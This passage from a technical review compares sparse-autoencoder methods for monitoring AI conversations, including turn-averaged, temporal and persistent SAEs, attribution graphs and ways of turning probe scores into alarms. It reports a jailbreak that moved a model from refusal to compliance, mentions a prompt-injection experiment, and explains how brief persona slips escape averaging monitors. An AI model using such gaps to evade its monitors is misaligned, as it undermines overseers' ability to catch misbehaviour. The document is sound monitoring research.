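An ordinary SAE can still describe a turn if it reads each token separately and a later step combines the feature values. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, studied this order of steps in sentence embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare sentences. Many embedding models produce them by averaging token vectors. The researchers approximated each token vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 64, which they had also trained to predict grammatical labels. The embedding s is then approximately a sum of the dictionary's directions dₖ, each multiplied by its average value z̄ₖ over the sentence. Direction k contributes

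aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

If an embedding consists of two perpendicular directions of length 1 with average values of 2 and 1, their contributions are the squares of those values, 4 and 1, or 80 and 20 per cent of the total. In a sample of 20,000 English sentences, nouns and verbs contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. This may not hold for chat models, since some of them gather context at punctuation tokens. A plain average gives those tokens the same weight as all the others.

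Tehenan and colleagues point out that an average cannot distinguish steady use of a direction from one large spike. Over four tokens, a value of 1 at each token and a value of 4 at one token and 0 at the other three both average 1. If the activations are decomposed before averaging, an analyst can check the token values. A turn-averaged SAE has no token values to check, and neither does the SAE in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which takes finished sentence embeddings as input.

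Another way to combine token values is to take each feature's maximum, as *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does to describe whole documents. *Latent Terms* (2026) builds a search index from SAE features and uses sums, because a maximum discards weaker activations that recur through a text.

### Two tests with opposite winners

Der and colleagues compared five lists of features for each of 2,000 turns outside the training data. One list came from the turn-averaged SAE. Two came from the ordinary SAE and two from the nested SAE, with one list from each ranking features by their summed activation over the turn and the other by their maximum activation. Claude had written a short description of every feature, based on the 25 examples that activated it most.

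For the coverage test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised each turn under 24 headings, including topic, tone, persona and certainty. It then compared two feature lists with the summary and chose the list that described the turn more completely. For the discrimination test, it received one list and ten texts and had to identify the text that the list came from.

| Feature list | Coverage comparisons won | Right text identified |
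|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary, maximum | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary, sum | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 70.6% |
| Nested, maximum | 3.4% | 57.3% |

The 87.9 per cent win rate is an average over four alternatives, one of which lost almost every comparison. Against only the ordinary SAE's maxima, turn-averaged features won 79.7 per cent of comparisons. In a shorter account of the work in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report that turn-averaged features were preferred over per-token features 77 per cent of the time.

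The rankings differ because a feature for one unusual word helps in the discrimination test but adds little in the coverage test. A text is easiest to recognise by its rarest detail, while most headings in the coverage test concern the turn as a whole. A monitor for persona needs coverage, and one that searches for mentions of a particular chemical needs discrimination.

Chance in the discrimination test is 10 per cent, so 73.9 per cent is well above chance. The score is still modest, because the nine wrong texts were random turns and the topic alone should often have ruled them out. Many of the descriptions may be too general.

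Averaging doesn't always make texts harder to identify, however. Wang and colleagues used features of one passage to look for another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the best token-level SAE. Features for particular words are little help in this test, whereas in Der and colleagues' test the exact text was always among the candidates.

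#### How far the results depend on an AI judge

Language models described the features, summarised the turns and judged the comparisons. The coverage result was sensitive to the judge's set-up. When Der and colleagues supplied the opening words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to fix its format, turn-averaged features were preferred in 49.1 per cent of comparisons. Without those words, they were preferred in 83.1 per cent in the same check. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the figures were 82.7 per cent with the opening words and 62.7 per cent without. The researchers concluded that Sonnet was unreliable when given the opening words. But the set-up clearly affects the size of the advantage, so a monitor's designers shouldn't treat 87.9 per cent as a stable property of the method.

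Another measure, which used no judge, was the cosine similarity between the summary entries and the feature descriptions. Turn-averaged features again came first, scoring 0.663, compared with 0.617 for the ordinary SAE's maxima. The nested SAE's sums came second, although the judge had ranked them fourth.

The feature descriptions may also have given turn-averaged features an advantage. Claude described these features from whole turns, but described ordinary features from text with individual tokens marked, which encourages descriptions of single words. Wang and colleagues showed their judge the same kind of passages for every SAE and hid which SAE each feature came from. Averaging still doubled the share of high-level features, so labelling doesn't explain all of the advantage.

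They also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan, after a rewrite removed telltale words such as "wait". They set each feature's threshold to give at most 5 per cent false alarms on ordinary text. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 per cent of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent. The test was especially hard for the token-level features because the rewrites removed the words that had activated them most.

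### Tracing influence between turns

An attribution graph maps how features affect one another and the model's output. Each node is an active feature or a possible output token, and each edge estimates how much one node raises or lowers another. With turn-averaged features, the number of nodes depends on the number of turns rather than tokens. This reduction matters most for attribution graphs because the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of nodes.

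For these graphs, Der and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 on both user and assistant turns. SAEs trained only on assistant turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times higher on user turns, so a monitor covering both sides of a conversation should use SAEs trained on both.

The edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in a later layer has the weight

W(A→B) = (1/n) Σₜ αₜ (d · gₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in A's turn, αₜ is A's activation at token t, and d is A's direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient gₜ measures how B's average input over its own turn responds to a small change in the residual stream at token t. The product d · gₜ is therefore the effect on B of a small push along A's direction at that token. The formula multiplies this effect by A's activation and averages over the turn.

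A turn-averaged feature has the same activation αₜ at every token. Suppose a turn has two tokens, with d · gₜ equal to 0.2 at the first and 0.4 at the second. A turn-averaged feature with an activation of 3 has an edge weight of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. An ordinary feature with activations of 6 and 0 also averages 3, but its edge weight is ½ × 6 × 0.2 = 0.6, because it is active only at the first token, where its effect is weaker.

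#### Finding the relevant instruction

In one test, the researchers checked whether a graph could show which part of a system prompt a reply depended on. Claude wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of different instructions, and eight user messages, each aimed at one paragraph. For each message, the researchers calculated the target paragraph's share of the system prompt's total influence on the output, then subtracted its share when the user made a neutral request.

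The target's share rose in all eight cases. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. With turn-averaged features, the rises were small, between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. A message from a user who felt hopeless raised the share of the paragraph about a crisis hotline from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent, still below the 8.3 per cent each paragraph would have if all 12 had equal influence. The paragraph with the assistant's name already had 20.2 per cent under the neutral request.

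A monitor therefore could not identify the relevant instruction by picking the largest share; it would need a neutral request for comparison. The ordinary and nested SAEs produced almost the same shifts, so averaging made the graph smaller but not more accurate.

#### Checking the edges

Der and colleagues also checked the edge weights by intervention. For each edge from A to B, they added a vector of length 1 along A's direction at every token of A's turn and measured the change in B. They tested the 40 largest edges between layers in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The change had the predicted sign in at least 95 per cent of cases in every graph.

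The sizes of the effects matched less well, particularly for turn-averaged features and in longer conversations. Some mismatch is inevitable because every intervention pushed a feature by the same amount, whereas an edge weight also depends on how active the feature was. The interventions measured changes in other features, not in what the model wrote.

Another check measured how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than through the parts of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The nested SAE scored highest. The turn-averaged SAE, which produced the most compact graphs, scored lowest, so its graphs leave the most influence unexplained.

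#### From refusal to repetition

The researchers used one graph to explain a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. The graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then traced the strongest edges back by hand from the repetitive output.

The path they found led from a feature for repetitive text at layer 21 to one at layer 16 for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. It continued to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons (layer 11) and AI safety disclaimers (layer 6). With the ordinary SAE, they found no feature for jailbreak prompts, and the path led to features for chemical names and the JSON data format.

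This explanation of how the conversation went wrong is plausible, but people chose both the conversation and the path, and finding a coherent path among 110,000 edges is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be to remove the jailbreak feature and see whether the model still starts repeating itself.

### What the hand-picked examples add

Der and colleagues also picked individual turns to illustrate the difference between the SAEs. In one, the assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. A turn-averaged feature activates on incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the ordinary SAE's features cover only digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged feature could be detecting errors, which would be very useful to a monitor, or it could be responding to the puzzle itself, since the texts that activate it most are wrong answers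 to nearly identical puzzles. Running it on the correct answer would help to settle this.

In a more systematic search for features linked to personas, the researchers had Qwen answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged or suppressed a trait, then ranked features by how much more active they were when the trait was encouraged. For sycophancy, the top ten included features for flattery and enthusiastic agreement, but the top feature was for friendly farewells. For hallucination, the top feature was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is nearly the opposite. Such rankings can suggest features to monitor, but someone still has to check each one.

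The longest texts were documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, around 150 times the average length in training. The turn-averaged SAE treated each as a single segment. From about 50 documents, the researchers selected an investment report and a paper on computer graphics. Turn-averaged features picked up macroeconomics in the report and computer graphics in the paper, both of which the ordinary SAE missed. For the paper, they also included deep learning, which seems out of place because the paper is about drawing individual blades of grass. The two examples suggest that the method still works at this length, but they don't show how often. Both documents also have one main subject, which makes them easy cases for averaging.

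### When a turn has two topics

The mean of the user's third turn in the running conversation lies somewhere between the script and the bereavement. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out how far such a mean is from its parts. Take k sentence vectors of length 1, and let D be the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs. The average cosine between a sentence and the mean is then

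√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

This value is 0.95 for ten similar sentences with D = 0.1, 0.71 for two unrelated sentences with D = 1, and 0.32 for ten unrelated ones.

Gao and colleagues also separated the effect of mixing topics from that of length. They lengthened sentences in several ways and checked whether each sentence's nearest neighbour in a text-embedding model stayed the same. Repeating a sentence up to ten times made almost no difference. Joining it to the next sentence or to a random one reduced the rate at which the nearest neighbour stayed the same to about 70 per cent, and adding more sentences reduced it further. This fits the results on long documents, since a long text about one subject is easier to average than a short text about two.

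Different mixtures can also have similar means. A turn that discusses code and then grief may end up close to one that combines them throughout, such as a request for help with a program that prints funeral booklets. The two turns differ in how widely their activations spread around the mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure the loss for a pair of texts as

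(1 − difference between the means) × difference between the spreads

with both differences scaled from 0 to 1. On pairs of Wikipedia texts, four pretrained models had average losses of 0.12 to 0.40. Further training to distinguish texts usually reduced the loss, in the best case from 0.40 to 0.02. Chat models don't normally receive this training, so their means may hide more than those of a good embedding model. A monitor could store a measure of spread alongside each mean.

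*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out that an average also ignores order. A reply that starts in character and ends out of it may have a similar mean to one that does the reverse. The means will differ somewhat, because attention makes each activation depend on the text before it, but they don't directly record the direction of change. A brief slip out of character in a long reply may hardly affect the mean.

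The most direct remedy is to split a turn where its topic changes and average each part separately. For written reasoning, *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also encodes each step together with the steps before it, so that the features can concentrate on what the new step adds. However, averaging over a shorter segment is a weaker low-pass filter. In an average over ten tokens, a feature that was active at only one of them keeps a tenth of its original strength.

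## Features that last for different lengths of time

An alternative to averaging is to keep one reading per token but train the SAE so that some features stay active for as long as a topic or task lasts. Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage this because it ignores token order.

### Training without order

The loss of an ordinary SAE has one term per token:

loss = Σₜ [‖xₜ − decoder(zₜ)‖² + penalty(zₜ)]

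Here xₜ is the activation at token t, zₜ is the list of feature values, and the penalty keeps most of those values at zero. Shuffling the activations before training would leave the sum unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this as an assumption about probability. If the penalty stands for the negative logarithm of a prior probability, adding penalties over tokens is the same as multiplying probabilities:

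P(z₁, z₂, …) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × …

Probabilities combine this way for independent rolls of a die, so training assumes that the features at one token carry no information about those at the next, and that token 500 needs about as many features as token 5.

An ordinary SAE can still have a feature that stays active throughout a passage, because each activation already reflects earlier text through attention and the encoder could detect the topic at every token. But training doesn't reward the SAE for doing so consistently, and topic features compete with features for the current word because only a limited number can be active at once.

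### How much structure there is

Lubana and colleagues compared the activations of two language models with an artificial signal whose statistics do not change with position. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily through a text but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. They also fitted each activation as a weighted combination of earlier ones, and found that a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of its variance. Some of this fit is automatic, because in a model like Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, even 500 unrelated vectors would cover more than a fifth of the dimensions.

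Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used a control that separates the effect of a continuing document from that of ordinary grammar. They took natural documents and compared them with strings of sentences drawn from different documents. Sentences in the control are intact, but no topic carries over from one to the next. For features of ordinary SAEs, they measured how long the activation keeps pointing along a feature's direction after the feature has been active:

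R(τ) = (mean projection τ tokens later − overall mean) / (mean projection when active − overall mean)

If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later, R(10) is 0.5. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, R was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens of a natural document, but fell to about zero much sooner in the shuffled text. In the fitted curves, persistence at 64 tokens is about 26 per cent of its one-token value in natural documents and 2 or 3 per cent in shuffled ones. Most of the lasting signal therefore depends on the document staying on its subject.

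In a further test, Luo and colleagues measured how much this persistence helps reconstruction by adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's features to an ordinary SAE's output. In Pythia-160M, features from the previous token removed at most 0.89 per cent of the remaining error, and those from 32 tokens back removed at most 0.22 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, the gain was about 0.4 per cent at one token and had almost disappeared at 16. Features from unrelated text gave no gain. The persistence is real, but using it improves an SAE's reconstruction only slightly.

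How long features last also depends on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured autocorrelation, the average product of two standardised activations a fixed number of tokens apart. Autocorrelation decayed more slowly with distance in deeper layers, and SAE features there lasted longer. Removing the persistent features reduced the autocorrelation, while removing a non-persistent one did not. This suggests reading slowly changing state from deeper layers, but a layer can be too deep. When Lubana and colleagues moved their method from the middle of a Llama model to a layer 81 per cent of the way up, the part that depends on context no longer dominated. They suspect that late layers drop context that isn't needed to predict the next token.

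### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues divides its dictionary in advance. One fifth of the features are high-level and have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The low-level features then fill in what is missing. An extra loss term makes the high-level features at neighbouring tokens agree. Training uses a batch of token pairs, each from a different place in the data, and for pair i the term is

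−log [exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

where zᵢ holds the high-level features at one token, zᵢ′ holds those at the token before it, s is the cosine, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all pairs in the batch. A mirrored term starts from the earlier token.

Suppose there are two pairs, and a token's features have a cosine of 0.9 with those of its own neighbour and 0.1 with those of the other text. The term is then 0.37. If the SAE gave every token the same features, both cosines would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69. This comparison with other texts, which makes the loss "contrastive", stops the high-level features from becoming constant.

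On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance in activations, compared with 76 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Probes on its features were better than probes on the ordinary SAE's features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on the squared change between neighbouring tokens, probe performance fell by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for questions, and the high-level features became less smooth.

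The term covers only adjacent tokens, so it does not directly reward a feature for lasting through a paragraph. When the researchers paired each token with a random earlier one instead, identifying the question improved by 0.11 and identifying parts of speech worsened by 0.10. People designing a monitor for topic or persona would probably accept that tradeoff.

### Separating the predictable from the new

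Lubana and colleagues split every activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention module computes the predictable part from earlier activations, using the current activation as its query. A sparse code, called the novel code, then describes the rest. The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the novel code only, so the predictable code can use as many features as it needs and be correlated from token to token. The researchers call the method Temporal Feature Analysis, but the conference abstract of *Priors in time* calls it "Temporal SAE", which is also the name of a different method by Bhalla and colleagues.

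The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's size, but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance when used alone. The novel part explained about 65 per cent. This is consistent with the predictable part holding the large, slowly changing component and the novel part holding most of the differences between tokens. Lubana and colleagues also split the activations by frequency into slow and fast halves. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54.

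To test event boundaries, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clearly separated events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens were in the same event than when they were in different events, while ordinary SAE codes were not very similar in either case. But tokens in the same event are also closer together, and the predictable codes of close tokens draw on nearly the same context, so part of the difference would appear wherever the boundaries were. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would remove this effect.

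The dialogue result has a similar weakness. On a two-dimensional map of 1,000 conversations, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. But the extracts were 350 tokens long and mostly contained a single exchange, so the user's tokens nearly always came first, and a code that tracked only position would separate the speakers fairly well. Longer conversations in which the speakers alternate many times would be a better test.

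### One code for several positions

A crosscoder is an SAE that encodes several activations together and reconstructs all of them from one shared set of features. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces temporal crosscoders, which do this for activations at different token positions. This favors features that help reconstruct activations at several positions over those that help at only one. How many positions a feature can span depends on how many the crosscoder encodes together.

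The same work introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real-world tasks for comparing these methods. Temporal crosscoders came first in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones, more than any other design, but other methods did better on the remaining two. They detected backtracking at a 40 per cent higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15 per cent more effective at inducing it. The 40 per cent is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50 to 70 per cent or from 5 to 7 per cent.

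### A timescale for each feature

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both fix in advance which part of the code is slow. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE learns a timescale for every feature. At each token, the encoder produces a sparse activation a(t), as in an ordinary SAE. Each feature also has a state h(t), which the decoder uses to reconstruct the model's activation:

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1−λ)a(t)

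The coefficient λ lies between 0 and 0.999 and is the only addition, one number per feature. With λ = 0, the state is just the current activation. With λ = 0.9, a feature that is active at one token with a value of 10 has a state of 1 there, then 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The state falls by half after

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(λ)

tokens, which is about 69 tokens at λ = 0.99 and 693 at the cap of 0.999. The table shows how much of a state remains if the feature is not activated again.

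| λ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 20 tokens | After 256 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median, Pythia-160M) | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.918 (a slow feature, Gemma-2-2B) | 8 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.999 (cap) | 693 | 98% | 77% | 14% |

Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and reset the state to zero at the start of each. For a feature at the cap with a constant activation, the state would have reached only 23 per cent of that activation by the end of a sequence. Training on such short sequences can hardly distinguish a timescale of a thousand tokens from one of ten thousand. The running conversation has about 400 tokens, but conversations with long documents or many tool calls can have tens of thousands. Over 10,000 tokens, even a state at the cap would decay almost to zero.

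The learned values are well below the cap. In Pythia-160M, 95 per cent of features had a λ below about 0.45, which means a half-life of less than one token. The highest λ among the examples that Luo and colleagues list is 0.918, for a Gemma feature about cosmology. Sequence length does not explain the low values, since increasing it from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median λ only from 0.122 to 0.151. A more likely reason is that earlier features improve reconstruction only slightly. Larger models learned longer timescales, but even in Pythia-12B, 95 per cent of features had half-lives below about 1.5 tokens.

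#### Following the subject

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features follow a topic by joining exam questions from different subjects into one text. At each token, they used a linear probe to identify the current subject from a subset of the SAE's features. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe's AUROC was 0.80 with the slowest 1 per cent of features, 0.56 with a random 1 per cent and 0.83 with all features. Choosing features by λ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels, so a monitor's designers could use λ to shortlist candidates without labelling anything.

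Over all pairs of tokens in one text with four subjects, the average cosine between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the same features' activations a(t), before accumulation, the gap was only 0.03. The activations at a single token therefore give a very weak indication of the subject, and adding them up over a few tokens gives a much stronger one.

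Features with half-lives of a few tokens can follow a subject for hundreds of tokens, probably because the text keeps reactivating them. The researchers found groups of features that tend to be active near one another, on topics such as sports or family. When a new document continued the old subject, the other features in a feature's group were more active than when the subject changed, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Repeated activation would also explain why, in a prompt-injection experiment, slow features still carried a signal long after the injected text. The language model itself supplies most of the long memory, and the SAE's state adds smoothing over a short distance.

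So in the running conversation, a slow feature for Python would stay active through the bereavement exchange only if the model's activations kept triggering it. If the model instead stores the script task and retrieves it later, as some of the evidence on tasks and emotions suggests, the feature's state would fade within a sentence or two and rise again at "header row".

#### Punctuation and explanations

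Slow features are active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. This fits the evidence that some models gather context at commas and full stops. It also means that a slow feature's a(t) may consist of brief activations at the ends of clauses, which the state carries across the words in between.

Slow features are harder to explain automatically. A language model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict where else it is active. Slow features scored 0.79 and fast ones 0.89 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.84 and 0.93 in Pythia-160M. Luo and colleagues applied this test to a(t) rather than to the state, and the model cannot predict from a description like "cosmology" which tokens in an article on cosmology will activate the feature. The lower scores may therefore be due more to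 the test than to the features. Testing whether the description predicts the average state over a paragraph would suit slow features better.

### Comparing the methods

Luo and colleagues trained most of these designs on the same data with the same dictionary size, which gives the fairest comparison so far. Their smoothness measure comes from Bhalla and colleagues. It takes each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens in a text, divides it by the change in the model's activation at that point, and averages over features. Lower scores are smoother. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

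| Method | Variance explained | Smoothness score, slow features | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.73 | 0.14 (all features) | 0.87 (all features) |
| Temporal SAE | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.85 (slow features) |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.62 | Not reported | 0.78 (novel part) |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.79 (slow features) |

The Persistent SAE's decoder uses several hundred non-zero states per token, while the ordinary SAE's uses about 20 features. When Luo and colleagues limited each decoder to its 20 largest inputs, the Persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance and the ordinary SAE explained 72%. Accumulating states therefore slightly reduces accuracy when only a few inputs are allowed per token.

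The comparison also contradicts some of the original results:

| Result | Original paper | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M, smoothness of high-level and low-level features | 0.09 and 0.17 | 0.18 and 0.11 |
| Temporal SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the same | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Temporal SAE on Gemma-2-2B, variance explained (ordinary SAE in brackets) | 0.75 (0.76) | 0.70 (0.73) |
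| Temporal Feature Analysis on Gemma-2-2B, the same | 0.79 (0.79) | 0.62 (0.73) |

The reversal on Pythia is the most serious, because the method is meant to produce high-level features that change less abruptly than low-level ones. Both groups used the same layer, dictionary size and split. The loss that Bhalla and colleagues print weights the two reconstruction errors equally, while Luo and colleagues weighted them 0.2 and 0.8. That difference alone is an unconvincing explanation, since the two groups' smoothness scores agree on Gemma. For Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion tokens and Luo and colleagues on half a billion. Lubana and colleagues also report that the two parts compete during training and that the novel part occasionally takes over, so results may vary between runs. Anyone who uses these methods in a monitor should measure smoothness on the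 SAE they have trained rather than rely on the label "high-level".

Other groups' tests of Temporal SAEs gave mixed results. Of the two token-level SAEs that Wang and colleagues tested, the Temporal SAE was better at finding passages from the same document. It also had the best overall recall of any SAE tested on unaltered passages of reasoning. But it failed to detect backtracking without telltale words, which suggests that its backtracking feature depended on the wording.

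Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, looked for phases in how GPT-OSS-20B solved maths problems, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. When they grouped tokens by their high-level Temporal SAE features, the groups changed at seemingly arbitrary places. Their own method compresses all the activations so far into a summary of 128 numbers, and trains the summary at each token to predict the summary at the next token. Groups based on these summaries stayed the same over many tokens and changed at recognisable steps. This evidence comes mostly from inspecting individual examples, and the groups' average interpretability rating was 5.7 out of 10. Still, it suggests that consistency between neighbouring tokens is not enough to reveal what stage a model has reached.

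### Whether smooth features are meaningful

A feature can be smooth without tracking discourse state. For example, a feature that counted tokens from the start of the conversation would change very little at each step, but it would not represent topic or persona. A contrastive loss rules out features that are constant everywhere, but it rewards any feature that differs between texts and stays the same within one, such as a feature for topic, language, formatting or source website.

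A state can also be smooth just because the Persistent SAE's update multiplies every new activation by 1−λ, so a state with a high λ cannot change quickly, whatever it represents. In Gemma-2-2B, the slow features' states had a smoothness score of 0.03, but their activations a(t) scored 0.26, rougher than an ordinary SAE's. The states' low score therefore shows only that the smoothing works, while the subject test shows that they contain something useful.

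Luo and colleagues also smoothed an ordinary SAE's features by applying their update with one fixed λ for all of them, then gave the subject probe the whole dictionary. The AUROC was 0.79 without smoothing, 0.91 at λ = 0.9 and 0.87 at λ = 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. The score fell at λ = 0.99 probably because the state still contained too much of the previous subject. The smoothed features reconstructed activations badly, explaining at most a third of the variance at λ = 0.9, and the probe did much worse when it could use only a few of them. But a monitor with a trained probe doesn't need to reconstruct activations. If it can read every feature, a moving average over an ordinary SAE is a strong baseline that is easy to try.

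*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar evidence from video. The correlation between features in consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original representation and 0.277 after an ordinary SAE. Smoothing the features afterwards could restore the correlation. Contrastive training raised it only slightly, to 0.299, but also improved a probe's accuracy.

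Measures with a control give better evidence that a feature tracks meaning. Wang and colleagues calculate how often a feature is active in two neighbouring chunks of the same document, then subtract how often it is active in two chunks of the same lengths from different documents. If the rates are 30 and 10 per cent, the feature scores 20 points. A feature that is active everywhere scores zero, however smooth it is. Cross-Chunk scored highest on this measure. Formatting and writing style also persist within a document, so a monitor's designers would still need to check that the feature stays active when the format changes and stops being active when the topic changes but the format doesn't.

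### Abrupt changes

Some changes of discourse state are sudden. The running conversation turns to the bereavement within one message, and a persona can change in one sentence. A Persistent SAE responds to such a change at the same rate as it loses old information. If a feature's activation jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, its state after n tokens is 1 − λⁿ. If the disclosure is 40 tokens long, a grief feature would reach 97 per cent of its new level by the end of it at λ = 0.918, 33 per cent at λ = 0.99 and 4 per cent at the cap. With an alarm threshold of one half, the feature at λ = 0.99 would not raise an alarm until 69 tokens after the change, well into the assistant's reply.

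A brief change may end before a feature reaches the threshold. If the assistant drops out of character for ten tokens and then recovers, a feature at λ = 0.99 rises to only 10 per cent of its full value. The long timescales that would make a feature useful for following a persona over a whole conversation would also hide a short slip.

Training penalties differ in how strongly they discourage abrupt changes in a feature. With a penalty on squared differences, a feature that goes from 0 to 1 in one step incurs a penalty of 1, while one that takes ten equal steps incurs 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so training favours features that blur a boundary. The contrastive loss also favours gradual change, but only one pair of tokens in a long passage crosses each boundary, so one sharp change adds little to the total. The Temporal SAE's encoder reads one activation at a time and has no state of its own, so its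 features can stay active after a boundary only if the model's activations still contain something they respond to.

Bhalla and colleagues saw features persist in this way when they joined four unrelated texts. Most of the leading features switched at the joins, but some stayed active in later texts. They suggest that the model retains earlier context and that the SAE makes this visible. If so, a monitor following the whole conversation might correctly report during the condolences that the model still retains information about the script. The features could also be too broad. Running the later text on its own would distinguish these explanations, because a feature that reflects retained context should then be inactive.

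The smoothness score uses only the largest change in each text, so a feature that switches on once, exactly where the topic changes, can score as badly as one that flickers at every token. Ranking SAEs by this score could therefore favour those that respond late to real boundaries. To avoid this, one could count how often a feature switches on and off within human-marked segments and separately measure how quickly it responds at their boundaries.

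A monitor can combine timescales, using a Persistent SAE's activations a(t) to time a change and its states h(t) to check whether the change lasts. Temporal Feature Analysis gives a similar pair of signals. Sudden turns in a story show up mainly in the novel code, and the predictable code then settles into a new pattern. Event segmentation theory describes boundaries in a similar way. In the running conversation, a sharp rise in grief features at the word "died" could be a false alarm, with the word referring to a crashed process. That would be much less likely if the features' states were still high at the end of the message.

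## Turning token scores into an alarm for a conversation

A monitor that runs a probe at every token has to combine each turn's scores into one, then determine after each turn whether the conversation so far justifies an alarm.

### Combining scores within a turn

The table lists the usual rules. The probe's score at token t is zₜ, and positive scores are evidence for whatever the probe detects. The last two columns show the result of each rule on two versions of a 400-token turn. In one, ten adjacent tokens score 8 and the rest score −1, as might happen if the assistant left its persona for half a sentence. In the other, only one token scores 8.

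| Rule | Score for the turn | Ten adjacent tokens at 8 | One token at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | The final zₜ | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ zₜ | −0.78 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | Highest zₜ | 8 | 8 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | Σ wₜzₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(zₜ/φ) | 7.96 | 7.58 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | The same | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| Attention | Σ wₜzₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ) | Depends on q | Depends on q |
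| Rolling mean | Highest mean over any 16 tokens in a row | 4.6 | −0.44 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA), α = 0.5 | Highest eₜ, where eₜ = αzₜ + (1−α)eₜ₋₁ | 7.99 | 3.5 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | The same | 4.86 | −0.10 |
| Top-K windows, K = 8 | Mean of the eight highest 16-token means | 4.6 | −0.44 |

In the softmax and attention rules, the weights wₜ add up to 1. Softmax gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature φ sets how much more. Attention computes its weights using a second learned direction, q, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. The EMA figures assume the average had settled at −1 before the high scores began.

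With an alarm threshold of 0, the mean misses the ten-token slip because the other 390 tokens outweigh it (dilution). The maximum catches the slip but also raises an alarm for the lone token, which could be a single misread word. The rolling mean catches the slip and ignores the lone token. An EMA does the same if α is small, but with α = 0.5 the current token supplies half of the average, so one high score is enough to raise an alarm.

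For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation:

(1/n) Σ (w · xₜ + b) = w · x̄ + b

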